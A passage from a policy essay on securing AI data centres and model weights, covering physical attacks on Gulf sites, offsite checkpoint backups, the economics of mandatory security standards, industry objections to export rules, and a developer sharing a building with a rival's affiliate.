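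Agreements about staff or hardware do not protect a building from drones or missiles. The attacks on Gulf data centres reported in 2026 show that a neighbouring state can damage a site without renting anything. A developer in the Gulf should have a courier take recent checkpoints to another country, since a tight cap on outgoing data would prevent sending them over the network. If the courier went weekly, destroying the site would erase about half a week of training on average, though replacing the accelerators would take much longer.

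### Should minimum standards be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory standards is Nevo's point that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. Suppose security measures add 2 percent, or $200 million, to the cost of a $10 billion site, and a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion. The measures are worth buying for the public as a whole if they lower the chance of theft over the site's life by 4 percentage points, but for the developer alone they have to lower it by 20. These figures are invented, but the developer's threshold is higher whenever others bear part of the harm.

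The timing of standards also matters, because walls and cable routes are hard to change once built. Reuters cites a forecast that US data-centre capacity will grow by nearly 120 percent by 2030. If so, more than half of the 2030 capacity will be new, and standards introduced in 2029 will come too late for most of that new capacity. Shah and Feldman propose minimum requirements for building access, staff screening and hardware vetting at sites with sensitive AI projects.

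Opponents worry about cost, delay and lost sales. The Commerce Department called the Diffusion Rule's framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Freifeld (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments also protested against it. The administration wants other countries to build on American technology, and customers who find the conditions too burdensome may buy from China instead. The administration also found it hard to agree on a replacement, and withdrew one draft in March 2026. A detailed standard could also become outdated quickly, or encourage companies to focus on passing audits when they should be looking for attackers.

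Fear of lost sales is a good reason to be careful about imposing conditions on foreign customers, but a much weaker reason not to regulate the sites where American developers keep their own weights. Those developers are unlikely to switch to Chinese chips because they have to vet technicians. Cost is a strong objection to requiring SL5 buildings but not to requiring a list of tenants and contractors. Governments could start by requiring developers of the most capable models to know who their neighbours are, keep weights on separate servers, vet everyone with unescorted access and report break-ins. The more expensive requirements could wait until somebody has tested them.

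### The lease on the floor above

None of these American measures would remove the rival's affiliate from the hypothetical building. The building is in a foreign country, so the US committee has no authority over who rents there. If the affiliate's parent is Chinese, the November rule may limit how many American accelerators the affiliate can use, but the affiliate could still rent its floor.

The developer's best chance comes when the affiliate's lease ends. It should negotiate now for first refusal on that floor and for notice if the affiliate sublets. It could also pay the affiliate to leave early, but the rival would learn from an offer well above the market rent how much the halls below are worth. If the host country has its own investment review, the developer can report its concerns there, as someone did in Wyoming. It should still expect to share the building for a couple of years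 while officials decide.
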